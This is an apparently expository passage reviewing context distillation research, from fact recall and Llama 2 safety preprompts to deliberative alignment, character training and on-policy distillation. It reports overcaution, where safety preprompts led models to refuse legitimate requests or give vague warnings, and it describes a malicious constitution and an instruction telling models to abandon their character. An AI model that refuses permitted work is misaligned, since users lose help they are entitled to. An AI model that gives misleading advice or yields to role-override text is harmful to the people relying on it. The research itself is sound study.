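Kujanpää and colleagues varied the number of training questions for the *New York Times* articles. The distilled model scored 83.0% with 5 training questions per test question (about 27 per article) and 96.8% with 200 (more than 1,000 per article). The recovered share rose from 75% to 98%. The generator had no access to the test questions, so extra questions helped by covering more of the facts that someone might ask about.

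In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) distilled short passages into a smaller model and reported each score as a percentage of the model's score with the passage in its prompt. The student reached 98.8% when it practiced on the test question itself, using the teacher's answer. When it practiced on other questions about the same passage instead, it reached 50.6% with 20 questions, 60.1% with 50 and 65.0% with 100. The weights clearly had room for any one answer, so the student scored lower because it had too little practice on questions that called for that answer.

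Full coverage is much harder for long documents. Cho and colleagues distilled 20 research papers of up to about 9,000 tokens, training a separate model on each with 600 to 1,300 questions. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with a reference answer. The Llama model scored 0.148 without the paper and 0.764 with it. Standard distillation raised the score without the paper to 0.442, recovering 48% of the gain from having the paper. Having the teacher write fresh answers throughout training raised the score to 0.515, and the best method reached 0.558, or 67% of the gain. Cho and colleagues used about as many questions per document as the largest number in Kujanpää and colleagues' test, but their papers were longer and their scoring was stricter, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

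Cho and colleagues also tried training the student on answers that it wrote itself, with the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence reversed. This scored only 0.390. They traced the shortfall to two causes by using lists of random codes, which a model can learn only from the document. The first is that, with the reversed divergence, the slope of the loss for a token is proportional to the student's probability for it, so training barely raises the probability of tokens that the student rates as unlikely. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.99. The usual divergence produces a slope of −0.989 and the reversed one about −0.011, which is roughly 86 times smaller. The second cause is that the student's mistakes limit what it can learn from its answers. If the code is ABCD and the student starts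 with X, the rest of its answer can't teach it what follows A.

A model that can recall individual facts may still have difficulty combining them. Kujanpää and colleagues used HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs, but trained the model only on questions about single paragraphs. The Llama model scored 53.0% before training, 73.7% after distillation and 79.5% with retrieval. Distillation recovered 78% of the gain from retrieval, compared with 95% for the *New York Times* questions.

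### Inputs on which the context should have no effect

A developer also needs the model to keep its old behavior where the context is irrelevant. Snell and colleagues tested this by distilling prompts that each contained one false fact and an instruction not to change others. If a prompt placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, the model should use the new location however a question is worded, but should still place the Louvre in Paris. The student's score on reworded questions about the altered facts rose from 34% to 79%, above the teacher's 73%. On related facts that should have stayed the same, its score fell from 80% to 48%. The teacher scored only 58% on those, so distillation reproduced a fault of the prompted model and made it somewhat worse.

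Charakorn and colleagues found a similar problem in a faster alternative to distillation, in which a separate network reads a passage and produces the weight changes in under a second. The network had been trained only on questions related to the passage. When they gave it the sentence "You are a useful assistant" instead of a relevant passage, the resulting model scored 0.096 on the usual questions, compared with 0.201 for the original model with that sentence in its prompt. After standard distillation of the same sentence with ten generated questions, the model scored 0.211.

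Kujanpää and colleagues reduced such damage by adding practice inputs unrelated to the documents. They trained the student to match the original model on these inputs, with no document in the original model's prompt. Distillation alone had lowered the Llama model's average on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 38.3% to 34.0%, while supervised fine-tuning had lowered it to 31.9%. When unrelated inputs made up half of each training batch, the distilled model scored 37.2%, and its accuracy on the *New York Times* questions fell only from 93.6% to 92.9%.

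## Safety prompts and written principles

Meta used context distillation to make a publicly released assistant safer. A safety prompt should make a chatbot more careful with dangerous requests without changing its other answers. Developers therefore face the same difficulty seen in Snell and colleagues' experiments with false facts, where the student's answers changed on questions that the prompt should not have affected.

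### Llama 2's safety prompts

*Llama 2* (2023) describes three kinds of safety training for the assistant Llama 2-Chat. Meta first fine-tuned it on a few thousand safe answers to dangerous requests, then used RLHF with a reward model that scored answers for safety. The third method was context distillation, which Meta considered a quick way to improve its answers to requests written to draw out unsafe responses. RLHF could then improve these answers further.

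To train Llama 2-Chat with context distillation, Meta placed a short "preprompt", such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before each adversarial request. Meta automatically generated many versions of the preprompt by filling templates with adjectives like "respectful" and "wise". The model answered with the preprompt in place, and Meta then fine-tuned it on the request and its own answer, without the preprompt. Anthropic's 2021 student models had learned to match a teacher model's probabilities on existing text, whereas Llama 2-Chat trained on whole answers that the prompted model had written.

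Annotators had labeled the adversarial requests by type of risk, so Meta could also write a more specific preprompt for each type. The one for false information told the model to refute the misinformation, give evidence with sources and encourage the user to ask for more. Answers scored highest for safety when the model wrote them with a specific preprompt, lower with a generic one and lowest with none.

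A higher safety score did not always mean a better answer. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks for a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. The model declines under both a generic and a specific preprompt. With the generic one, it states that the landing was real. With the specific one, it cites its "programming rules" and recommends fact-checking and credible sources. Meta calls the second answer more relevant, but that answer never mentions the moon or gives any of the evidence the preprompt asked for. A model trained on this answer would learn to cite rules that are no longer in its prompt.

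### Vague answers and needless refusals

Meta found that distilling a safety preprompt on ordinary requests could make the model less helpful and more likely to refuse legitimate questions. It therefore used the method only on adversarial requests. Even on those, the preprompt made some good answers worse, because the model overemphasized it and gave generic warnings.

A preprompt like "You are a safe and responsible assistant" can make the model more cautious about all requests because it doesn't specify which ones are dangerous. Training on the resulting answers makes that caution persist without the preprompt. When the original answer is already safe, adding the preprompt has little benefit and may make the answer less relevant.

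Meta's solution was to let the safety reward model choose between the two answers to each request. If y₀ is the original answer, y₁ is the one written under the preprompt and r is the safety score, Meta kept y₁ for distillation only when

r(y₁) > r(y₀)

Suppose the original answers to two requests score 0.2 and 0.9, and the preprompt changes these scores to 0.7 and 0.8. Using the preprompt for both raises the average from 0.55 to 0.75. Using it only for the first raises the average to 0.80. Meta saw the same pattern in its data, where the preprompt greatly raised the scores of answers that had scored poorly but lowered some that had scored well.

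The reward model was trained on people's choices of the safer answer, so it was better at screening out unsafe answers than unhelpful ones. A vague refusal could still replace a useful answer that had a small safety flaw. Meta protected ordinary requests separately, by leaving them out of this stage.

Meta also measured false refusals, though not for context distillation alone. It trained versions of the model with different amounts of safety data and found that false refusals were more common in those trained with more. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of requests in the general helpfulness tests. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless requests that Meta chose because they sounded dangerous, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

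The safety scores for the different preprompts measure the teacher's answers, so they can't show how much of the preprompts' effect the student recovers. Meta's comparisons with other chatbots can't show this either, because Llama 2-Chat had a system prompt in those tests that again told it to be safe and avoid harmful content.

Newer methods can have the same problem. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) tests four ways of training a model on its own answers, supervised by a copy with safety guidance in its prompt. The trained models gave more formulaic refusals and shorter answers, and made less use of input images. Two versions did slightly better than the original model on two safety benchmarks, but judges preferred their answers for helpfulness only 25% and 21% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

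These models' answers had few words in common with the guidance (an overlap of at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the models were not simply repeating it. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 8% of tokens provide 80% of the training signal in this kind of distillation. This may be because a safety prompt mainly affects a few decisions, such as whether to begin a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from them.

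### OpenAI's deliberative alignment

Llama 2-Chat had to infer what counts as safe from example answers. OpenAI tried to teach the rules themselves to its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, it put the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt. The model wrote a chain of thought that referred to the policy, followed by an answer.
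3. A judge model that also had the policy scored the results, and OpenAI discarded the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removed the policy and fine-tuned the model on the request, the chain of thought and the answer.
5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded responses that the judge scored highly.

The second, third and fourth steps are context distillation with a filter. For a request x, chain of thought c and answer y, fine-tuning increases

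log p_θ(c, y | x) = log p_θ(c | x) + log p_θ(y | c, x)

The first term trains the model to recall the relevant rules from the request alone, and the second trains it to answer in line with that reasoning. When Snell and colleagues distilled addition, they discarded the teacher's written steps and kept only the sum. OpenAI kept the written reasoning, which contains parts of the policy, so the model puts some of the missing prompt back into its context before it answers. This only works if the model recalls the policy correctly, since an incorrect rule will also shape the answer.

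In OpenAI's main example, a user asks for an untraceable way to take payments on an adult website. The user writes the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request and notes that the website may be legal but the user wants to hide from the police. It then recalls that the policy forbids helping users break the law, and refuses.

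OpenAI reports that, compared with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 refused more requests designed to get around safety training and answered more harmless questions that sound dangerous. Improving a model at one of these tasks often makes it worse at the other. The detailed policy may have helped o1 avoid the overcaution seen with Llama 2's preprompts, because o1 could reason about whether a rule applied to the request. But the four models differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether o1 follows the policy as well from memory as it would with the text in its prompt.

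### What reinforcement learning adds

OpenAI ran ablation studies, which leave out parts of the training to measure what each contributes. *LLMs之o3*, a Chinese commentary that reprints the introduction to OpenAI's paper, reports their conclusion that training on the chains of thought provided a "strong prior" and reinforcement learning then refined the model's safety reasoning. Later experiments on other models gave some figures for what each stage contributed.

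*RePolicy* (2026) trains a safeguard, a model that flags unsafe behavior by AI agents. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 58.5 to 87.0 with fine-tuning on examples, then to 88.2 with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning therefore provided 96% of the total gain. On one of the six benchmarks, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 72.2 to 62.8. The safeguard learns to select and apply policies when judging other systems, which is a different task from recalling a policy while answering a user.

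Studies of models that answer users suggest a larger role for reinforcement learning. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) found that a model trained only by reinforcement learning was safer than models given only specialized fine-tuning. The safest models had fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning without an earlier imitation stage left a safety gap of more than 10% at three model sizes. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a small model earned higher rewards throughout reinforcement learning if it had first trained on examples of safety reasoning, though higher training rewards don't guarantee safer behavior in use.

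The contributions of imitation and reinforcement learning can't simply be added up, because reinforcement learning can reward good safety reasoning only when the model already produces some, and imitation makes such reasoning common from the start. None of these experiments repeats OpenAI's training, so the 96% from the safeguard is not an estimate for o1.

### The same method in GPT-5

OpenAI kept the distillation stage for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the model again reasons with the policy in its prompt, then trains on the result with the policy removed. But OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany the policy. Earlier models had to choose between complying and refusing, while GPT-5 can also give a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail.

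The researchers introduced this option because of a weakness in o3, which OpenAI had trained by deliberative alignment. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks remotely. It fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Under the policy on wrongdoing at the time, whether to answer depended on what the user seemed to be asking for. The inconsistency may therefore come from the policy itself, and a student that had learned the policy perfectly could make the same mistake.

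Yuan and colleagues also changed the reward for reinforcement learning to

rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ

where hᵢ is the helpfulness of response i and sᵢ is its safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 would earn 0.1, and a safe overview with scores of 0.6 and 1 would earn 0.6. Llama 2's filter compared answers on safety alone, so it had no comparable way to prefer the overview to the refusal.

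To test the new approach, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 requests taken from ChatGPT, the version trained with the new approach was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Both versions had learned from a prompted teacher, but the instructions and the rewards used afterward both differed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

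OpenAI also revised its policy on wrongdoing for GPT-5 to focus on whether an answer would make harm materially easier. A developer can change a rule in a system prompt by editing the text, but changing a rule in the weights requires more training. Adaptive Safe Context Learning, the method in the 2026 work on the safety-utility trade-off, instead teaches the model to look up the relevant policy when needed. One version of the model in the experiments cited its "safety guidelines" without looking anything up. The experiments suggest that keeping the rules separate from the reasoning better preserves the model's reasoning ability.

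### Learning from contrasting prompts

A student that imitates a prompted teacher perfectly will be only as good as the teacher. In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) tried to do better by adding an opposite prompt. The model answers each request once under a positive prompt, for example with the word "harmless" in parentheses beside the assistant's name, and once under a negative prompt with "harmful" in its place. The method labels the first answer as better without checking either. A preference model then learns from these pairs instead of from human choices, and the rest works as in RLHF.

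This can make a student surpass its teacher. In the earlier example, a courtesy prompt raises the assistant's probability of being polite from 0.2 to 0.9. Suppose a rudeness prompt lowers it to 0.1. If each pair has one answer from each prompt, then in 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) the answer labeled better is polite and the other is rude. In 1% of pairs (0.1 × 0.1) the reverse is true, and in the rest both answers are polite or both are rude. The preference model therefore learns to favor politeness by 81 to 1, a difference in score of ln 81, or about 4.4.

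Reinforcement learning then maximizes this score minus the KL penalty described earlier, again weighted by λ. At the optimum, the odds of a polite answer are

(0.2 / 0.8) · 81^(1/λ)

With λ = 1 the odds are 20.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.95. A smaller λ brings the probability closer to 1. With context distillation on the courtesy prompt alone, the target would be 0.9.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights and no previous assistant training. They fine-tuned the context-distilled model on answers from the same positive prompts that RLCD used. LLaMA-7B wrote the training answers in one set of experiments, and the larger LLaMA-30B wrote them in another. For each task, people compared 200 pairs of responses on an eight-point scale, with the two scores in each pair adding up to 9. GPT-4 chose the better response in 1,000 pairs.

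| Measure | People, RLCD vs. distillation (7B data) | People, RLCD vs. distillation (30B data) | GPT-4 preferring RLCD (7B / 30B data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.51 vs. 4.49 | 4.80 vs. 4.20 | 69.7% / 64.5% |
| Helpfulness in the same conversations | 4.69 vs. 4.31 | 4.88 vs. 4.12 | 67.7% / 69.3% |
| Helpfulness when users want advice | 5.73 vs. 3.27 | 5.72 vs. 3.28 | 89.5% / 74.9% |
| Story outlines | 5.67 vs. 3.33 | 5.78 vs. 3.22 | 71.8% / 62.2% |

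RLCD had a clear advantage in helpfulness and story outlines, but people saw almost no difference in harmlessness when LLaMA-7B had written the training answers. The preference model may have been the cause, since it agreed with human judgments of harmlessness only 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 64.4% for helpfulness.

One example suggests why the judges often preferred RLCD. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context-distilled model replied "The light bulb." The RLCD model wrote a full paragraph about Edison's inventions and their influence. This answer is more informative but less accurate, because it wrongly lists the video camera. RLCD also differs from context distillation in two ways, using both negative examples and reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well context distillation would do if reinforcement learning followed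 it, as in OpenAI's method.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that the positive prompt doesn't always produce the better answer, so its method also has the model score both answers. Meta had used its safety reward model for much the same reason. Yang and colleagues found that having a model relabel the pairs works only if the model is good enough. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the results of the original labels 76% to 89% of the time. With LLaMA-30B, the two kinds of label were about equal on most measures, but relabeling was better for story outlines.

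### Training a character from a written constitution

AI companies also use written principles to give an assistant character traits, such as curiosity or open-mindedness. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this training. They wrote 11 constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements. In the constitution for the humorous character, for example, the assistant says it isn't afraid to tease gently. Other characters were loving, sarcastic, poetic or deliberately malicious.

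The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a range of requests with the constitution in its system prompt. The students, smaller Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion weights, answered the same requests without the constitution. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the teacher's answer more probable relative to the student's own without a separate preference model. The method combines the prompted teacher of context distillation with RLCD's contrast between a better and a worse answer, but it produces the worse answer with no prompt instead of a negative prompt.

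DPO's setting β plays the same role as λ above. For the polite assistant, pairs of prompted and unprompted answers would favor politeness by 36 to 1 (0.9 × 0.8 against 0.1 × 0.2). With β = 1, the optimal odds of a polite answer are 9 to 1, which equals the prompted model's probability of 0.9. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1, which on its own would push the probability almost to 1. They also added two terms to the loss, including a KL penalty for stability, and real training stops well before the optimum. Still, the calculation shows that the method's optimum can be a stronger character than the prompt produced.

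In a second stage, called introspection, each student wrote about its new character and talked to a copy of itself. It then trained on 10,000 of these reflections and 2,000 conversations. In one reflection, a Llama model with a nonchalant character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles it followed. This model could restate its constitution, much as o1 could recall a safety policy, but it also added details that were not in the constitution.

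### Instructions to drop the character

Maiya and colleagues tested whether models would keep their characters when told to abandon them. They took 500 requests not used in training and added one of eight instructions to each. One such instruction was to ignore any role-play and answer according to the model's "real identity". They then checked whether a classifier could identify the character from each response. Models that had their character only from a system prompt often returned to the style of a generic assistant. The trained models kept their characters more reliably on average, and introspection strengthened the effect.

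They also tried activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. Steering worked fairly well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen, and it sometimes produced exaggerated or incoherent text.

A system prompt makes the character look like a role, so a prompted model follows the instruction by dropping it. After training, the character may be what "real identity" refers to, so the model can follow the same instruction by staying in character. The test is therefore good evidence that training changed the model's default behavior, but weaker evidence that the model would keep its style if a user plainly asked for a different one.

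Another test put the original assistant's style into the conversation. The untrained model answered a request first, and the trained one then had to respond to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were as follows:

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After distillation alone, a single answer in the old style often made the model revert to its old assistant persona. This weakness would be easy to miss in tests that use a new conversation for each question. Introspection reduced it considerably, but Maiya and colleagues did not determine whether the cause was the extra detail about the character, the longer conversations or more training.

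The language model GLM 4.5 Air also judged the fully trained models' responses to be more coherent than those of prompted models in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. GLM 4.5 Air was also the teacher whose answers the trained models had learned from, so it may have favored a style like its own. Maiya and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with human raters and other judges.

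### Changes beyond the written principles

The training affected traits that the constitutions do not mention. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly had models choose between two of about 150 traits and act on the choice without revealing it, while a judge identified the chosen trait. Training strengthened the intended traits and weakened their opposites, even though the constitutions describe only desired behavior. The three models also became more alike, with the average correlation between their trait rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

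Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the spirit of a constitution as well as its wording. This is useful when a developer can't list every desirable trait, but a short list of principles can also change many things its writer did not consider. The method works for bad characters too. Training on the malicious constitution lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%. That constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, so the lower score may partly reflect successful training.

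For the benign characters, Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of ability, and most of their results support this. One exception is the Qwen model, whose score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with a loving one. Both drops are several times the standard error of each score, 1.2 points. The same two versions of the model gained more than ten points on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Neither character's constitution was meant to change these scores.

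## Learning from the student's own answers

In most of the experiments described so far, the student trained on text it had not written, such as web pages or the prompted model's answers. Researchers call this off-policy training. In on-policy training, the student writes the text itself. Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research brought this approach to context distillation in February 2026. In their method, On-Policy Context Distillation (OPCD), the student answers without the prompt, and the prompted teacher scores every token of the answer.

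### Mistakes that the teacher never makes

An off-policy student learns to continue text written by the teacher, but in use it has to continue its own. If each token it writes has a 0.1% chance of being one the teacher would never have written there, about 63% of its 1,000-token answers will contain at least one such token, and the student hasn't been trained to continue from that point. One mistake can lead to more, so the problem grows with the length of the answer.

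Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Training on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only the result of each game. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

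### Forward and reverse KL

Ye and colleagues also switched from the forward KL divergence, D_KL(teacher ‖ student), to the reverse KL, D_KL(student ‖ teacher). The reverse KL weights each difference between the two distributions by the student's probability instead of the teacher's.

Suppose the prompted teacher knows two good methods for a problem and rarely makes a mistake. One student spreads its probability too widely, while another concentrates on a single method:

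| | Method A | Method B | Mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | – | – |
| Spread-out student | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Concentrated student | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The forward KL favors the spread-out student because it heavily penalizes neglecting method B, which the teacher uses half the time, while the reverse KL favors the concentrated student because it heavily penalizes mistakes the teacher would rarely make. The choice between them matters only while the student still differs from the teacher.

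OPCD therefore changes two things at once, the source of the text and the order of the KL divergence. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, tested each change separately in ordinary distillation, using a small Qwen model and math problems. On average, the reverse KL raised accuracy by 2.45 points and training on the student's own text raised it by 1.80. But when the training answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long, the student's own text added 3.55 points and the reverse KL added 1.21.

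The reverse KL also made the student's answers less varied. In the longer training, it lowered the average chance that at least one of several attempts would be correct. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* derives its method from the reverse KL but reports that the forward KL worked best. The case for training on the student's own answers is therefore stronger than the case for using the reverse KL.

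### The training procedure

OPCD repeats four steps:

1. The student receives a question without the prompt and writes a complete answer.
2. The teacher, usually a frozen copy of the original model, receives the prompt, the question and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but computes next-token probabilities at every position in that answer.
3. The training program computes the reverse KL at each position, using the 256 tokens the student considers most probable, and averages the results over the answer.
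4. It adjusts the student's weights to lower this average. The updated student then answers new questions.

For a question x, a prompt C and a student's answer y with |y| tokens, the loss is the average of

(1/|y|) · Σₜ D_KL( p_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_T(· | C, x, y₍<t₎) )

where p_θ is the student, p_T is the teacher, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t.

Zhao and colleagues show that minimizing the reverse KL at a given position works like reinforcement learning with a reward of ln(p_T / p_θ) for each token. For the spread-out student, the reward is ln(0.02/0.30), or −2.71, for the mistake and ln(0.49/0.35), or +0.34, for either good method. Training therefore makes the mistake less likely and the good methods more likely.

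### Medical questions and harmful content

Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts that another method had optimized. The medical prompt tells the model to analyze the options carefully and explain its choice using established medical knowledge. The safety prompt gives guidelines for judging whether a short text is offensive or hateful, including advice on sarcasm and emotional tone. Each test had 500 questions, and training took 50 updates with batches of 128.

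| Test and model | No prompt | Prompted | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
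| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

On-policy distillation did better than off-policy in five of the six comparisons. Several of the differences are small for tests of this size, since a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The distilled models were all tested without the prompt, and Wang and colleagues found that putting the prompt back after such training can lower accuracy.

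### Notes from mathematics and games

The other experiments distilled a model's notes on its own past attempts. After each problem or game, the model recorded general lessons without seeing a correct solution, and Ye and colleagues joined the notes from 30 attempts into one long prompt. In a typical mathematics note, the model recommended looking for repeating patterns in remainders. The games were Frozen Lake, on a 3-by-3 grid with two holes, and Sokoban, on a 6-by-6 grid with one box to push to a target. The researchers withheld some of the rules, so the model had to work them out. In one Frozen Lake note, it mistook the holes for walls, although its advice to avoid them was still correct.

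Condensing the attempts into notes was important. Accuracy on a mathematics validation set rose from 75.1% to 77.4% when the prompt contained notes, but fell to 70.5% when it contained the earlier problems and complete solutions instead.

The following results use the best of 300 sets of notes, chosen on separate validation problems:

| Task and model | No notes | Notes in prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
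|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

With randomly chosen notes, on-policy distillation scored 79.7% in mathematics and 26.5% in Frozen Lake, again outperforming both off-policy distillation and keeping the notes in the prompt.

When Ye and colleagues put notes written by Qwen3-8B into the prompts of smaller Qwen models, the smaller models became less accurate. They improved when Qwen3-8B kept the notes in its own prompt and acted as their teacher. But as in Anthropic's 2021 experiments, these students also had a more capable teacher.

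### How a student can beat its prompted teacher

After on-policy distillation, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.5 points higher on medical questions than it had with the prompt, so the student must differ from its teacher in some way that raises its score. Its recovered share is 218%, and the shares for on-policy distillation in the six system-prompt tests range from 135% to 256%. The shares can exceed 100% because they count every improvement from training, including any that didn't come from the prompt.

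Ye and colleagues attribute the results of the notes experiments to the student practicing on training questions that the original model never saw. The system-prompt students also trained on questions from the same datasets as the test. Neither group received correct answers, but practice could still make a student more consistent. If the teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a student that always gives the teacher's most common answer will be right every time. The student will also be wrong every time the most common answer is wrong, so consistency helps only if the teacher's most common answers are usually right.

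Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* that a student can improve even when the teacher's prompt has no useful information about the problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems by on-policy context distillation. Putting correct solutions in the teacher's prompt raised average accuracy on three competition tests by 10.6 points. An instruction to cut unnecessary reasoning and answer quickly raised it by 17.5 points, and an instruction to commit to a single approach raised it by 16.9. An instruction to question every step raised it by only 1.7. Solutions to unrelated problems also produced substantial gains.

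Prompts that made the teacher more certain about the next token generally produced larger gains. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary on-policy distillation can work even when the teacher solves none of the training problems, and attributes the gains to the pattern of the teacher's uncertainty. Ye and colleagues report no control with an irrelevant prompt, so their results don't show how much of the improvement depended on the content of the medical prompt or the notes.

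Some of the 52-point gain from distillation on the safety test may also come from learning the answer format rather than from better judgment about hate speech. Without the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7%, although guessing between yes and no would give about 50%. Either many of its answers were missing or in the wrong format, or it strongly favored one verdict. The question already specified the format, but the safety prompt repeated it and told the model to give its verdict before explaining, which would also help it reach a verdict within the 512-token limit.

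Finally, the choice of checkpoints favored the distilled models. Ye and colleagues saved the student every two updates, so a 50-update run gave 25 checkpoints. For the notes experiments, they reported the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test itself, and for the system prompts they averaged the three best. If 25 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would overstate their accuracy by about two standard errors, or 2.5 points for the 1,000 mathematics problems and more than 8 for a game tested 128 times. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, so the real effect is probably smaller.

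Even so, selection could explain the student's leads over the prompted model of 1.9 points in mathematics, 6.9 in Frozen Lake and 5.5 in Sokoban. It can't explain the rise in Sokoban from 9.4% to 53.9%, or all of Llama-3.2-3B's 9.9-point lead over its prompted version on medical questions.

### Less forgetting on unrelated tasks

To test for side effects, Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B and then asked the student medical questions. Its accuracy stayed about the same as before with on-policy training but ended up about 4 points lower with off-policy training. On-policy training had a smaller advantage on the instruction-following test described earlier. Off-policy training on Frozen Lake notes had lowered that score by about two points, but with on-policy training it stayed almost unchanged, at 67.1%. After Sokoban, the scores were almost equal,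 at 82.4% for on-policy training and 82.3% for off-policy.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, offer an explanation based on a simple simulation. They represented a language model's abilities as a curve with two humps, one for existing knowledge and one for a new task. Once training with the forward KL had closely matched the new task, the old hump's overlap with the target had fallen by 12 percentage points. The reverse KL moved the new hump and left the old one largely intact. With a single hump for everything, the reverse KL caused more forgetting than the forward KL. Chen and colleagues argue that real models are closer to the two-hump case.

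In tests on Llama and Qwen models, fine-tuning on answers that the original model had written before training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers as it trains. Having the model write new answers only at the start of each pass through the data still reduced forgetting substantially. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit without generating new text for every update.

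### Keeping the teacher fixed

OPCD performs much worse when the teacher changes along with the student. Ye and colleagues tried giving both the same continually updated weights, so that they differed only in the prompt. Accuracy in Sokoban was 18.8%, compared with 53.9% with a frozen teacher. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 50.0% instead of 56.8%. Some runs with the changing teacher got worse as training continued.

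A frozen teacher gives the student a fixed target. If the teacher shares the student's weights instead, an update that makes a bad move more likely for the student can also make the teacher rate that move more highly, so the teacher may fail to correct it. In Sokoban, the model with shared weights recovered only 24% of the notes' benefit.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists two alternatives to a frozen teacher: copying the student's weights to the teacher at intervals, or making the teacher a running average of the student's past weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* normally uses a running average, which changes slowly enough to limit the instability.

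### Behavior the student rarely produces

On-policy training is limited because the teacher can only score what the student writes. Hao and colleagues grouped math problems by how often the student solved them in 128 attempts. On-policy distillation did better than off-policy distillation on problems the student solved more than 60% of the time. On problems the student never solved, off-policy distillation helped substantially but on-policy distillation barely helped, even though the prompted teacher did much better than the student.

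They then taught a model invented facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. With off-policy distillation, the student learned all four lengths quickly. With on-policy distillation, it learned the shortest answers first and the longest last, because it had to produce the beginning of an answer before it could learn what came next. Cho and colleagues had seen the same difficulty with random codes. To solve this, Hao and colleagues have the teacher rewrite only the faulty part of the student's answer, then train the student on that part.

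It is also unclear how well on-policy training teaches students to correct their own mistakes, which was one of the reasons for using it. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on problems that it often failed, using ordinary on-policy distillation from a larger model. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the KL divergence between student and teacher decreased. They suggest that a teacher given a flawed solution may continue it rather than correct it, so imitating the teacher reinforces the error.

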